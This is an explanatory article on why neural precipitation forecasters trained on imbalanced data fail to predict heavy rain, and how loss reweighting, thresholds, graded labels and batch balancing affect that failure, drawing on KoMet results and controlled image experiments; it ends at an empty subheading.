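# Why learned forecasters collapse on rare classes, and which loss reweighting fixes help

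## How a forecaster can score well and never forecast the rare class

Weather services have long forecast quantities such as rainfall and wind strength by numerical weather prediction (NWP), which simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a computer. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to make these forecasts. Some networks work directly from radar or satellite observations, while others correct the output of an NWP model, a step known as post-processing.

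A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training runs the network on past cases with known outcomes and gradually changes those values to reduce a number called the loss. The loss function computes this number by measuring how far the network's output is from what happened, so in effect it defines what counts as a good forecast during training.

Learned forecasters often have trouble when the outcome people care about most is rare. *Benchmark Dataset for Precipitation Forecasting by Post-Processing the Numerical Weather Prediction* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2022) presents KoMet, a public dataset that pairs the output of a Korean NWP model with hourly rain readings from 484 weather stations for July and August of 2020 and 2021. The readings fall into three classes. No rain (under 0.1 mm in the hour) makes up 87.24 percent of them, rain 11.57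 percent, and heavy rain (10 mm or more) 1.19 percent. Data with far more samples of one class than of another have a class imbalance. Networks trained on such data often collapse on the rare class, meaning they almost never forecast it correctly, even while their overall scores look excellent.

### Scores for a yes-or-no event

Checking forecasts against events starts with four counts. A hit (*a* in the formulas below) is a predicted event that occurred. A false alarm (*b*) is a predicted event that did not occur, a miss (*c*) is an event that occurred without a forecast, and a correct rejection (*d*) is a case where no event was predicted and none occurred.

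In KoMet, 119 of every 10,000 points have heavy rain, where a point is one station at one hour. Three hypothetical forecasters each make predictions for 10,000 points with that proportion of heavy rain. The first never predicts heavy rain. The second, a selective forecaster, predicts it at 300 points and is right at 60 of them, which gives 60 hits, 240 false alarms, 59 misses and 9,641 correct rejections. The third predicts heavy rain everywhere.

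| Score | Formula | Never | Selective | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.012 |
| Probability of detection (POD) | a / (a + c) | 0 | 0.504 | 1 |
| False alarm ratio (FAR) | b / (a + b) | undefined | 0.800 | 0.988 |
| Frequency bias | (a + b) / (a + c) | 0 | 2.52 | 84.0 |
| Critical Success Index (CSI) | a / (a + b + c) | 0 | 0.167 | 0.012 |
| Heidke Skill Score (HSS) | 2(ad − bc) / [(a + c)(c + d) + (a + b)(b + d)] | 0 | 0.274 | 0 |

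Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right, and the forecaster who never predicts heavy rain scores higher on it, with 98.81 percent against 97.0 percent. *Forecast verification*, an online guide to such scores maintained by meteorologists, warns that accuracy can mislead because it depends mostly on the most common category. Here that category is the 9,881 points without heavy rain.

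POD is the share of real events that the forecaster predicted. A forecaster can reach a POD of 1 by always predicting the event, so POD should be read alongside FAR, the share of event forecasts that were wrong. Frequency bias is the number of events forecast divided by the number observed. The selective forecaster's value of 2.52 means it forecast about two and a half times as many heavy-rain hours as occurred. Frequency bias doesn't measure whether the forecasts matched the events, so a forecaster could score the ideal value of 1 without a single hit.

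CSI combines hits, misses and false alarms into one number and excludes correct rejections, so it separates the selective forecaster (0.167) from the one that never predicts heavy rain (0).

HSS uses all four counts and subtracts the number of correct forecasts expected by chance. Placing 300 warnings at random among the 10,000 points would give 9,588 correct forecasts on average, nearly all of them points with no warning and no event. The selective forecaster is right 9,701 times, which is 113 more than chance. A perfect forecaster would be right 412 times more than chance, so the selective forecaster's HSS is 113/412, or 0.274. The formula with the factor 2 in the table is algebraically equivalent. When events are rare, HSS is close to 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI), so the two scores usually rank forecasters of the same event in the same order.

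CSI has its own weakness. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) manual *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014) notes that CSI tends toward 0 as the event becomes rarer. A forecaster who issues warnings at random, as often as the event occurs, gets a CSI of about 0.006 for an event with a frequency of 1.19 percent and about 0.061 for one with a frequency of 11.57 percent. A given CSI is therefore much harder to achieve for heavy rain than for ordinary rain, and scores are comparable only within one dataset and one definition of the event.

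### An old mistake

Meteorologists met this problem long before neural networks. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). His 2,803 forecasts contain 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct rejections, so 96.6 percent of them were right. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

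Gilbert proposed a better measure, hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. This measure, now called CSI, is 0.228 for Finley and 0 for the constant "no tornado" forecast. Four years later the mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected Finley's percentage for chance and derived the formula now known as HSS, which gives Finley 0.355. Doolittle added that "it is not maintained that it has any scientific value", objecting that any average over such unlike things as tornado and no-tornado forecasts is worthless, even after correcting for chance. The objection has some merit and is a good reason to read HSS together with POD and FAR.

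The results of Kim and colleagues show the same paradox. On heavy rain, their NWP model and three neural networks have accuracies between 0.983 and 0.986 but CSI values between 0.006 and 0.045. The two networks that tie for the best accuracy have the two lowest CSI values. A constant forecast of "no heavy rain" would have an accuracy of about 0.988 at KoMet's overall proportions, which is higher than all four.

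### Why a perfect probability model still forecasts "never"

A network can collapse to a CSI near zero for heavy rain even when its internal probabilities are good, though a CSI that low can also mean it has learned nothing about heavy rain.

Networks that sort cases into classes usually output a probability for each class, and these add up to 1. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the class that occurred. If heavy rain falls where the network gave it a probability of 0.08, the loss for that sample is 2.53. If the network had given it 0.60, the loss would be 0.51. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of these losses.

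Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss function, meaning that only the true probability gives the lowest average loss. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) starts from this property. If a certain kind of weather situation leads to heavy rain 8 percent of the time, the best output for that situation is exactly 0.08. In the ideal case, then, training ends with calibrated probabilities, so events given a 20 percent chance happen 20 percent of the time.

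Most applications then need a single category, and the default is to pick the likeliest class. In a simple case, a network with perfect probabilities might divide the 10,000 points into 300 threatening ones, where the chance of heavy rain is 20 percent, and 9,700 quiet ones, where it is about 0.6 percent. These groups contain 60 and 59 heavy-rain hours. The network's average cross-entropy is 0.051, better than the 0.065 of a model that gives every point the same 1.19 percent chance. But even at the threatening points, the chance of no heavy rain is 80 percent, so picking the likeliest class means never forecasting heavy rain, which gives a CSI of 0. If the user instead warns whenever the chance is above 10 percent, the same probabilities produce the table's selective forecaster, with 60 hits and a CSI of 0.167.

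Heavy rain has a frequency of 1.19 percent, so the odds against it start at 83 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the evidence at a point must be more than 83 times as probable under heavy rain as without it before heavy rain becomes the likelier outcome. The evidence at the 300 threatening points is about 21 times as probable, which is strong by most standards but far below 83. With three classes the threshold is slightly lower, since a class can be the likeliest with a little over a third of the probability, but heavy rain seldom reaches that either.

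Forecasting the most likely class at each point maximises accuracy, so if the rare class is never the most likely, a forecaster maximises accuracy by never forecasting it. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) shows that as an event becomes rarer, the best warning threshold under accuracy and several related scores moves to an extreme, where the forecaster either never warns or always does, however well the underlying model distinguishes events from non-events.

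Never forecasting the rare class is the right choice if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but few people who issue warnings weigh them equally. Autor and colleagues give the example of a doctor reading chest X-rays, who might consider a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That doctor should raise the alarm whenever the chance of pneumonia exceeds 1 percent. *Forecast verification* accepts deliberate overforecasting of a rare event when misses are costly, as with fog at airports. Nikolopoulos argues that in fields such as bank supervision, the cost of a miss grows roughly in proportion to the event's rarity. Where that assumption fails, a very rare event may deserve very few warnings. There is little reason to use a 50 percent threshold in any of these cases. Provost warned in a 2000 workshop paper on learning from imbalanced data that using standard classifiers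 on such data without adjusting the output threshold may be a "critical mistake".

### What class weights do

The most common remedy is loss reweighting, which multiplies each sample's loss by a weight so that errors on rare outcomes count for more. A weight shared by every sample of a class is called a class weight. With a class weight of 30 on heavy rain, the loss of 2.53 in the example above becomes 75.8.

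It is possible to derive what this does to an ideally trained network. Consider all the samples that look alike to the network, so that it has to give them the same output. Let p(c) be the true share of them that belong to class c, q(c) the probability that the network outputs for that class, and w(c) the class weight. The average weighted loss over these samples is

−Σ w(c) p(c) ln q(c),

where the sum runs over the classes. Now move a tiny amount of output probability from class A to class B. The loss rises in proportion to w(A)p(A)/q(A) and falls in proportion to w(B)p(B)/q(B). At the minimum no such move can help, so the ratio w(c)p(c)/q(c) must be the same for every class. Since the outputs add up to 1, this leaves only one solution:

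q(c) = w(c) p(c) / Σ w(k) p(k).

The network outputs the true probabilities multiplied by the weights and rescaled to add up to 1. With equal weights, it outputs the true probabilities.

Suppose the true chances at some point are 0.60 for no rain, 0.32 for rain and 0.08 for heavy rain, and the class weights are 1, 5 and 30. Multiplying each chance by its weight gives 0.60, 1.60 and 2.40, which add up to 4.60. Dividing each product by that sum gives the outputs.

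| Class | True probability | Weight | Product | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Rain | 0.32 | 5 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Heavy rain | 0.08 | 30 | 2.40 | 0.52 |

Heavy rain now has the highest output probability, so the network forecasts it even when its chance is only 8 percent. The network has no more information about the weather than before. The weights have lowered the warning threshold by inflating the output probability for heavy rain, so a reader who takes the 0.52 at face value will greatly overestimate the chance of heavy rain.

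In a two-class problem with weight w on the rare class and 1 on the common one, the network forecasts the rare class whenever its true chance exceeds 1/(1 + w). In the example with 300 threatening points, any weight between 4 and about 163 makes the network forecast heavy rain at those points only, instead of never. That range includes 83, the weight given by the common default of making both classes count equally in total. Above that range, the network forecasts heavy rain everywhere.

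Whether a lower warning threshold improves CSI depends on the forecaster's current CSI. An extra warning at a point where the true chance is p adds, on average, p hits and 1 − p false alarms, so it raises CSI only if p/(1 − p) is larger than the current CSI. At an 8 percent chance, that ratio is about 0.087. Extra warnings at that chance would raise a CSI of 0.045, the best heavy-rain value in KoMet's comparison, but lower the selective forecaster's CSI of 0.167. In either case, about 92 in 100 of the extra warnings would be false alarms.

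Real networks can follow the formula closely. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2 percent of them positive, and gave the positive class 1, 9 or 99 times the weight of the negative one. Only the equally weighted networks had calibrated outputs. The others' outputs were too high, by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts. With a weight of 99, a true chance of 1 percent should come out as 50 percent. The distortion is so regular that a user can undo it and recover the true probabilities. Caplin and colleagues think the fit is probably this good partly because they averaged the outputs of 80 networks for each image, which tends to cancel the overconfidence of single networks.

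Engineers sometimes change the data instead of the loss, by repeating rare samples or discarding common ones. Using 30 copies of each heavy-rain sample has the same effect on the average loss as giving each one a weight of 30, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan, contains a similar theorem for two classes. The two methods can still produce different networks because they affect training differently. Weights also work for forecasts of amounts, where a weighted squared error pulls the predicted rainfall toward the heavier values.

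Collapse can also have two causes other than the decision rule, the step that turns probabilities into a category. A network may be slow to learn the rare class, since the common classes supply most of the loss early in training and so drive most of the adjustments. Or the training data may hold too few examples. A few dozen storms will not show all the ways heavy rain can develop, and a network can memorise them without learning anything that applies to the next storm. Autor and colleagues draw a related distinction between choosing how to classify and learning how to classify, and they warn that weights which correct the choosing can weaken the learning. The network's probabilities on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training, help tell the causes apart. If they are clearly higher before heavy rain than at other times, as with the 20 percent and 0.6 percent above, a lower threshold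 will recover some skill without retraining. If the network gives nearly every point the same 1.19 percent, no threshold can do better than always or never forecasting heavy rain. Further training or a different loss may then help a network that is merely slow to learn, but a shortage of examples calls for more data or another source of information about the rare class.

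## Korean heavy rain: networks that got better at ordinary rain and lost the extreme

In KoMet, Kim and colleagues scored one physics model and three networks on the same forecasts, for both any rain and heavy rain. The networks beat the physics model on any rain but did worse than it on heavy rain.

The physics model is GDAPS-KIM, the Korea Meteorological Administration's global weather prediction model. KoMet contains one simulation per day, with hourly forecasts up to 89 hours ahead on a 12 km grid. The part of the grid around Korea has 3,250 points, and only 484 of them have a rain gauge, so Kim and colleagues filled the gaps in the training data by interpolating between gauges. To forecast one hour, a network receives three consecutive hours of simulated weather, with 12 variables at every grid point (rain, surface pressure, and several temperatures and humidities). It outputs the probabilities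 of no rain, rain and heavy rain at each point.

All three networks are established designs. U-Net, which comes from medical imaging, compresses a map step by step and then expands it. ConvLSTM passes information from each hour's map to the next. MetNet, designed for rain forecasting, adds a stage that combines information from across the whole map. Kim and colleagues trained each network for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and kept the version with the best CSI on held-out validation data.

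### Better at rain, worse at heavy rain

The scores below cover forecasts from 6 to 87 hours ahead.

| Event | Forecaster | CSI | POD | FAR | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (0.1 mm or more) | Physics model | 0.263 | 0.633 | 0.690 | 2.04 |
| | U-Net | 0.282 | 0.441 | 0.562 | 1.01 |
| | ConvLSTM | 0.296 | 0.387 | 0.444 | 0.70 |
| | MetNet | 0.314 | 0.468 | 0.512 | 0.96 |
| Heavy rain (10 mm or more) | Physics model | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.795 | 0.27 |
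| | U-Net | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.906 | 0.43 |
| | ConvLSTM | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.889 | 0.06 |
| | MetNet | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.838 | 0.08 |

For ordinary rain, the physics model's main fault was over-forecasting. It forecast rain about twice as often as rain fell, and 69 percent of those forecasts were wrong. The networks improved on it mostly by forecasting rain less often. That removed many false alarms but also some hits, so every network has a lower POD than the physics model but a higher CSI.

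The physics model had the opposite fault for heavy rain, forecasting it too rarely. For every 1,000 heavy-rain hours at the gauges, it forecast heavy rain 266 times and had 55 hits. MetNet forecast it only 79 times, with 13 hits, and ConvLSTM 59 times, with 7. U-Net forecast it 426 times, more than the physics model, but had only 40 hits. Heavy-rain accuracy was about 98.5 percent for all four models, so it does not reveal how much heavy rain they missed or how they differed.

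The false alarms suggest that ConvLSTM and MetNet have a different problem from the network in the earlier example, whose probabilities are good but never high enough to make heavy rain the likeliest class. If the networks were calibrated and forecast the likeliest of the three classes, at least a third of their heavy-rain forecasts should have been right. Only 16 percent were right for MetNet, 11 percent for ConvLSTM and 9 percent for U-Net, compared with about 20 percent for the physics model. The networks therefore gave heavy rain high probabilities in the wrong places, and lowering the warning threshold would not fix that by itself.

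The networks probably lost the extreme rain largely because they had too few examples of it. Kim and colleagues split the data by simulation, in a repeating pattern of about four days for training, two for validation and two for testing, which leaves roughly 60 training simulations out of 124 days. Each simulation runs for almost four days, so neighbouring ones cover much of the same weather, and the number of separate storms is smaller still. The overlap also means that one afternoon's rain can be a training target in one simulation and a test target in another, which, if anything, should have made the test easier.

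### Training the same networks again

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also trained the same three designs on KoMet, as baselines for their own weighted multi-task model in *PostRainBench*. They trained each design three times from different random starting values and reported the mean and standard deviation.

| Network | Rain CSI, 2022 | Rain CSI, 2023 | Heavy-rain CSI, 2022 | Heavy-rain CSI, 2023 |
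|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.282 | 0.300 ± 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.006 ± 0.005 |
| ConvLSTM | 0.296 | 0.302 ± 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.009 ± 0.007 |
| MetNet | 0.314 | 0.298 ± 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.005 ± 0.007 |

The two groups' rain scores agree fairly well, but their heavy-rain scores differ, though all are very low. U-Net's heavy-rain CSI fell by four fifths, taking it from best of the three networks to about level with the others. In another set of scores from Tang and colleagues, U-Net forecast heavy rain about twice for every 1,000 heavy-rain hours, compared with 426 times in the 2022 results.

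Random starting values can't account for the whole drop, since U-Net's best score in the three new runs was 0.010. Tang and colleagues also gave the networks six hours of simulated weather instead of three and trained for 50 epochs instead of 20, and either change may matter more for heavy rain than for ordinary rain. But random variation alone is large enough to make the heavy-rain ranking meaningless. For all three networks, the standard deviation of the heavy-rain score is nearly as large as the mean or larger, while for rain it is at most about 8 percent of the mean. If two models were trained once each on these data and had heavy-rain CSI values of 0.005 and 0.012, the difference would be almost no evidence that one was better.

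### Settings, inputs and finer classes

Kim and colleagues saw the same sensitivity when they varied their own settings. Changing the number of hours in the input window hardly affected rain CSI, but heavy-rain CSI was "extremely sensitive" to it. They also varied weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that discourages the network from memorising its training data, and the learning rate, which sets how big each adjustment to the weights is. Rain and heavy rain followed different trends for both settings. Someone who tunes a network on its rain score may therefore choose poor settings for heavy rain without noticing.

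The choice of inputs had an effect of similar size. When Kim and colleagues added or removed one variable at a time, U-Net's heavy-rain CSI ranged from 0.015 to 0.048. Removing surface temperature gave the best result for both classes, 0.317 for rain and 0.048 for heavy rain. The spread found in the later retraining makes it hard to tell how much of this is a real effect of the variable.

Information from neighbouring points also seems to matter. A simpler network that processed each grid point separately had a heavy-rain CSI of 0.001 and a frequency bias of 0.009. Its heavy-rain accuracy of 0.987 was still higher than that of any forecaster in the first table.

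One experiment trained MetNet on finer classes but still scored it at the usual thresholds of 0.1 and 10 mm. With five classes, divided at 0.1, 0.5, 5 and 10 mm, heavy-rain CSI rose from 0.012 to 0.048, just above the physics model, while rain CSI fell from 0.314 to 0.270. Both changes are probably due in part to forecasting whichever class is most likely. Splitting ordinary rain into three classes also splits its probability, so heavy rain can be the most likely class with a probability just over 20 percent. "No rain" can also be the most likely class more often, which is consistent with the drop in frequency bias for rain from 0.96 to 0.58. A version with a sixth class above 30 mm reached a heavy-rain CSI of 0.032, and two versions with four classes scored 0.011 and 0.016.

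### Pre-training and graded labels

In *Self-Supervised Pre-Training for Precipitation Post-Processor* (2023), An, Na and colleagues, a Korean group, tried two other ideas. They corrected forecasts made 25 to 30 hours ahead by a regional physics model with a 3 km grid. Their target was a gridded rain analysis that merges gauge, radar and satellite data, rather than readings from single gauges. Heavy rain made up about 0.75 percent of the training data, and the test month was August 2022.

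The researchers first tried self-supervised pre-training, which needs no rain observations. They hid 90 percent of the simulated weather maps and trained a network to fill in the hidden parts, so that it would learn how wind, temperature, humidity and rain vary together. Then they froze the part of the network that processes the maps and trained only the rest to forecast rain. Pre-training can use every simulated map, whether or not heavy rain fell, which makes it attractive when examples of the rare class are scarce.

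The second idea, called continuous labeling, was to replace the usual all-or-nothing training labels with graded ones. Normally an hour with 8 mm is labeled "rain", just like an hour with 0.2 mm. A graded label depends on where the amount lies between the two thresholds. Since 8 mm is about 80 percent of the way from 0.1 to 10 mm, its label becomes 0.2 rain and 0.8 heavy rain.

Graded labels act much like a class weight on heavy rain, because they let many hours of moderate rain push up the output for heavy rain. By the formula for class weights, a network trained on graded labels with equal weights, and given the exact coming amount, would forecast heavy rain for anything above about 5 mm. An and colleagues also used class weights of 1, 5 and 10, which lower that threshold to about 3.4 mm. Such a network should over-forecast, and on the example day they describe, 10 August 2022, the rain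 it forecast was too heavy.

| Forecaster | Rain CSI | Heavy-rain CSI |
|---|---|---|
| Regional physics model | 0.296 | 0.062 |
| MetNet | 0.276 | 0.007 |
| New network, graded labels only | 0.316 | 0.017 |
| New network, pre-training only | 0.329 | 0.060 |
| New network, both | 0.347 | 0.093 |

MetNet collapsed here as it had on KoMet, despite a different physics model, target and season's weather. The new network beat the physics model on heavy rain only when it used both changes.

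An and colleagues also reported that graded labels alone raised MetNet's heavy-rain CSI from 0.007 to 0.057. The second figure is doubtful because CSI can never be higher than precision, the share of heavy-rain forecasts that were right, and the precision printed beside it is 0.002. In a successor paper, *Self-Supervised Learning with Probabilistic Density Labeling for Rainfall Probability Estimation*, Lee, An and colleagues (2024) tested a similar labelling method on the same month and found almost no effect, with MetNet's CSI going from 0.006 to 0.007.

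Graded labels raised the heavy-rain CSI of Lee and colleagues' own pre-trained network from 0.042 to 0.096, compared with 0.060 for the physics model. Its rain CSI also rose slightly, from 0.381 to 0.392. On heavy rain, Swin-Unet rose from 0.006 to 0.042, while the weighted model of Tang and colleagues dropped from 0.063 to 0.028, perhaps because its loss already favoured heavy rain. Graded labels therefore seem to help some networks a lot, but the result depends on the rest of the design. Relying too heavily on them also led to heavy-rain forecasts over large areas, so Lee and colleagues mixed in some ordinary labels to limit this.

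### Dropping dry points

Undersampling, or discarding some of the common samples, is the simplest way to increase a rare class's share of the data. Kim and colleagues tried two forms. One kept a random 20 percent of the no-rain points in each map. The other kept no-rain points in a fixed ratio to rainy points and skipped maps with no rain. Averaged over ten random starts, the effect depended on the architecture, but they concluded that a more even class distribution can help.

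The first form probably has a limited effect on heavy rain, because it still leaves almost ten points of ordinary rain for each point of heavy rain. Keeping a fifth of the dry points changes the shares of no rain, ordinary rain and heavy rain from 87.24, 11.57 and 1.19 percent to about 58, 38 and 4 percent. For an ideally trained network, this is equivalent to giving both rainy classes a weight of 5. At a point where the true chances of the three classes are 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, the outputs become 0.23, 0.62 and 0.15. The forecast changes from no rain to ordinary rain, and heavy rain still has a much lower probability than ordinary rain.

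Lee and colleagues measured the effect on the regional data by lowering the share of no-rain points from about 90 percent to 80 and 70 percent. They either dropped dry points or added altered copies of rainier samples (flipped, resized, blended or with added noise).

| Training data | Rain CSI, ordinary labels | Heavy-rain CSI, ordinary labels | Rain CSI, graded labels | Heavy-rain CSI, graded labels |
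|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% no rain | 0.381 | 0.042 | 0.392 | 0.096 |
| 80%, dry points dropped | 0.366 | 0.060 | 0.381 | 0.096 |
| 70%, dry points dropped | 0.384 | 0.074 | 0.375 | 0.089 |
| 80%, rainy samples added | 0.370 | 0.050 | 0.381 | 0.078 |
| 70%, rainy samples added | 0.386 | 0.061 | 0.396 | 0.103 |

With ordinary labels, dropping dry points raised heavy-rain CSI from 0.042 to 0.074 and barely changed rain CSI. The heavy-rain gain is larger than the calculation for an ideal network would suggest, so part of it may come from faster learning, since heavy rain makes up more of the loss once many dry points are gone. With graded labels, dropping dry points did not help, and at 70 percent both scores fell slightly, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the smaller training set. Adding rainy samples up to the same share gave their best heavy-rain score, 0.103, but its lead over 0.096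 is too small to mean much if these scores vary between runs as they do on KoMet.

### Later Korean work

More recent Korean projects have used other data and changed the loss function more directly. *Development of AI-based precipitation forecasting at KIAPS* (Oh, Na and Park, 2026) describes a network that corrects the Korea Meteorological Administration's physics model up to 24 hours ahead and trains on CSI itself. Training needs a quantity that changes gradually, but CSI jumps when a forecast crosses the warning threshold. The usual solution is to replace the counts in CSI with sums of probabilities, so that a probability of 0.3 at a point where heavy rain fell counts as 0.3 of a hit. The network's CSI is 31 percent higher than the physics model's, but a relative gain can seem larger than it is when the starting score is low. On KoMet, a 31 percent gain would raise the physics model's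 heavy-rain CSI from 0.045 to only 0.059.

Global AI weather models have a related problem in the same region, where they tend to underestimate rain intensity in summer heavy-rain events (Shin, Choi and Park, 2026, *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models*). A common explanation is that training on squared or absolute error favours cautious forecasts. If a storm could hit any of several valleys, the map with the lowest expected squared error has moderate rain in all of them.

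Lee, Yang and Kim (2025), in *Improving Post-Processing for Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Deep Learning*, tried to counter this with an adversarial loss. A second network learns to tell real radar rain maps from the first network's maps, and the first network's loss rises when its maps are easy to tell apart, which penalizes smooth, washed-out rain. They trained on three warm seasons of European physics-model forecasts and tested on the summer of 2024. For 25 mm or more in six hours, the network had the best CSI of the six systems they compared and a frequency bias close to 1. For 50 mm or more it was still the best, while GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global AI model, was the worst. They credit the adversarial loss, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. GraphCast also works on a much coarser grid and learned its rain from a reconstruction of past weather instead of from radar,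 and either difference could make it miss heavy rain.

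## Why a network learns the rare class last: two controlled image experiments

A weather forecasting network can score near zero because it was trained on too few storms, because the weather is unpredictable or because the warning threshold is high, so it is hard to tell why it failed. Image classification removes most of this confusion. Researchers can take a balanced collection of labelled pictures, discard most of one class and compare training runs that are otherwise the same. Each picture also has one correct label, whereas nearly identical weather maps can precede heavy rain on one day and drizzle on another. Images are therefore a good place to study one possible cause of collapse, slow learning of the rare class.

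### Sixty animals for every vehicle

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, built such a case from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They pooled the six animal classes into one class of 30,000 training images, kept only 500 images of vehicles, and trained a small network to tell the two apart. They began with plain gradient descent, which uses all the training images for every adjustment.

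In the first epoch, the network began classifying every picture as an animal. Recall (the machine-learning term for POD) rose to 1 on animals and fell to 0 on vehicles, which is worse than random guessing. Recall on vehicles took hundreds of epochs to start recovering. Francazi and colleagues call this the minority initial drop.

A network with a single adjustable value shows where the drop comes from. Suppose this value sets one probability of "vehicle" for all images, starting at 50 percent, which gives every image a loss of 0.69. Lowering the probability reduces the loss on 30,000 animals and raises it on 500 vehicles, so training lowers it until the two effects balance at 500/30,500, or about 1.6 percent. The average loss has then fallen to 0.08, while the loss on each vehicle has risen to 4.1. A large network can do the same by shifting its outputs for all images at once. This is usually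 the quickest way to reduce the total loss, so the network in effect first learns how common each class is.

### The condition for both losses to fall

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable value. Each slope measures how much the loss changes when that value changes slightly. Gradient descent moves every value a small step against its slope. The total loss is a sum over samples, so the gradient is the sum of two per-class gradients, g(c) from the common class and g(r) from the rare class.

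A step of size η changes the network's values by −η(g(c) + g(r)). For a small step, the change in the rare class's loss is the product of its own gradient with this movement:

−η g(r) · (g(c) + g(r)) = −η |g(r)|² (1 + C cos α).

Here α is the angle between the two gradients and C is the length of the common gradient divided by the length of the rare one. The rare class's loss falls only if

1 + C cos α > 0.

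The condition for the common class is the same with 1/C in place of C, so it always holds when the common-class gradient is longer.

Early in training, each image contributes a gradient of roughly similar size, so C is close to the imbalance ratio. With C = 60, the cosine must be above −1/60, so the two gradients can be at most about 91 degrees apart. In a balanced dataset with C = 1, any angle below 180 degrees would work. Francazi and colleagues show that the problem occurs even with simple bowl-shaped losses, so it doesn't depend on the structure of neural networks.

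The condition also explains the recovery. Once the network classifies the animals correctly, they produce very little gradient and C shrinks. The vehicles start to influence training when the animals' gradient has fallen by a factor comparable to the imbalance ratio, so the delay should grow with that ratio. Since C measures gradients rather than samples, a class that is merely harder to recognise can cause a similar delay. A weight calculated from class counts fits the start of training better than the later stages.

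### Giving each class an equal say

If the trouble is the length of the common gradient, one remedy is to divide each class's gradient by its own length before adding them. Francazi and colleagues call this per-class normalisation. The change in the rare class's loss becomes

−η |g(r)| (1 + cos α),

which is negative unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. C has dropped out, so imbalance no longer makes the condition stricter.

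On animals and vehicles, normalisation raised the best average recall over the two classes from 73.3 to 87.6 percent on a balanced test set, and cut the number of steps needed to reach 70 percent from about 2,200 to 122. With a milder imbalance of 5,000 trucks and 714 cars, the final gain was small (80.4 to 82.8 percent), but training reached 70 percent in 17 steps instead of 272. The guarantee holds only for small step sizes, and the best learning rates were sometimes too large for both losses to fall steadily.

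Normalisation probably makes it harder to recover accurate probabilities, because it acts like a class weight that changes at every training step. The chest X-ray study had a single known weight that could be divided out afterwards.

### Small batches point the wrong way

Networks usually train on batches, small random groups of samples, and update their weights after each one. At a 60 to 1 imbalance, a batch of 128 images contains about two vehicles. The average gradient of two vehicle images is a poor estimate of the average over all 500, so the direction of the vehicles' contribution to each update is partly random.

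Francazi and colleagues calculate how much of each class's normalised batch gradient points in the right direction. The shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of samples from that class in the batch, so at the start of training it is about 60 times larger for vehicles than for animals. Normalisation corrects the gradient's length but leaves its direction just as noisy. On trucks and cars, batch training with normalisation still had the initial drop. When they also measured the shortfall and enlarged the rare class's step to compensate, the drop disappeared. This method is far too slow for ordinary use, but the result supports their explanation.

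Oversampling is a fix that takes less compute. It fills every batch with equal numbers of images from each class, reusing the rare images as often as necessary. The table gives the results for animals and vehicles.

| Training method | Best average recall | Steps to reach 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 81% | 1,540 |
| Balanced batches | 89.3% | 11 |
| Balanced batches and normalisation | 94.2% | 5 |

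This helps explain why repeating rare samples and weighting them can produce different networks, even though they affect the average loss equally. In a batch of 128, a weight of 60 multiplies the gradient from two vehicles, including its noise, while a balanced batch averages the gradient over 64 vehicles. Francazi and colleagues didn't test class weights for comparison, so their experiments support this explanation only indirectly. Adding normalisation to balanced batches didn't always help. With 100 image classes, balanced batches raised recall from 15.2 to 39.2 percent, but adding normalisation lowered it to 38.0 percent.

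The drop also appears outside images. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained networks on 30 two-class tabular datasets using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. On most of the datasets, recall on the rare training samples fell to 0 in the early epochs. One exception, with 110 common samples for each rare one, had classes that were very easy to separate. Another, at 111 to 1, had about 1,290 rare samples, which the network learned slowly. The drop occurred at 36 to 1 in a dataset with only seven rare samples, while a larger dataset at 42 to 1 avoided it.

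The networks eventually fitted the rare training samples but didn't generalise well to new ones. Random oversampling improved recall on the rare class, but mostly by making the networks worse at recognising the common class. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks had memorised the rare samples, which changing the order of learning can't fix by itself.

### Four digits, learned in order

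With several rare classes, a network also has to learn to tell them apart. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) took four digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals, and kept 100 training images of two of them and 10 of the other two. They trained one network with ordinary cross-entropy and another with weights inversely proportional to class frequency.

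The unweighted network could separate the two common digits by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it could not separate the two rare digits from each other until step 183. The weighted network could make all three distinctions by about step 70. Accuracy on new images followed the same pattern, and the rare digits improved much earlier with weighting.

When 0 and 1 were the rare digits, the weighted network classified them correctly almost from the start. It took longer when the rare digits were 2 and 3, probably because they look more alike than 0 and 1 do. Weighting sped up learning of the rare digits in every combination that Zhao and Thrampoulidis tried.

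#### Why the order follows from the labels

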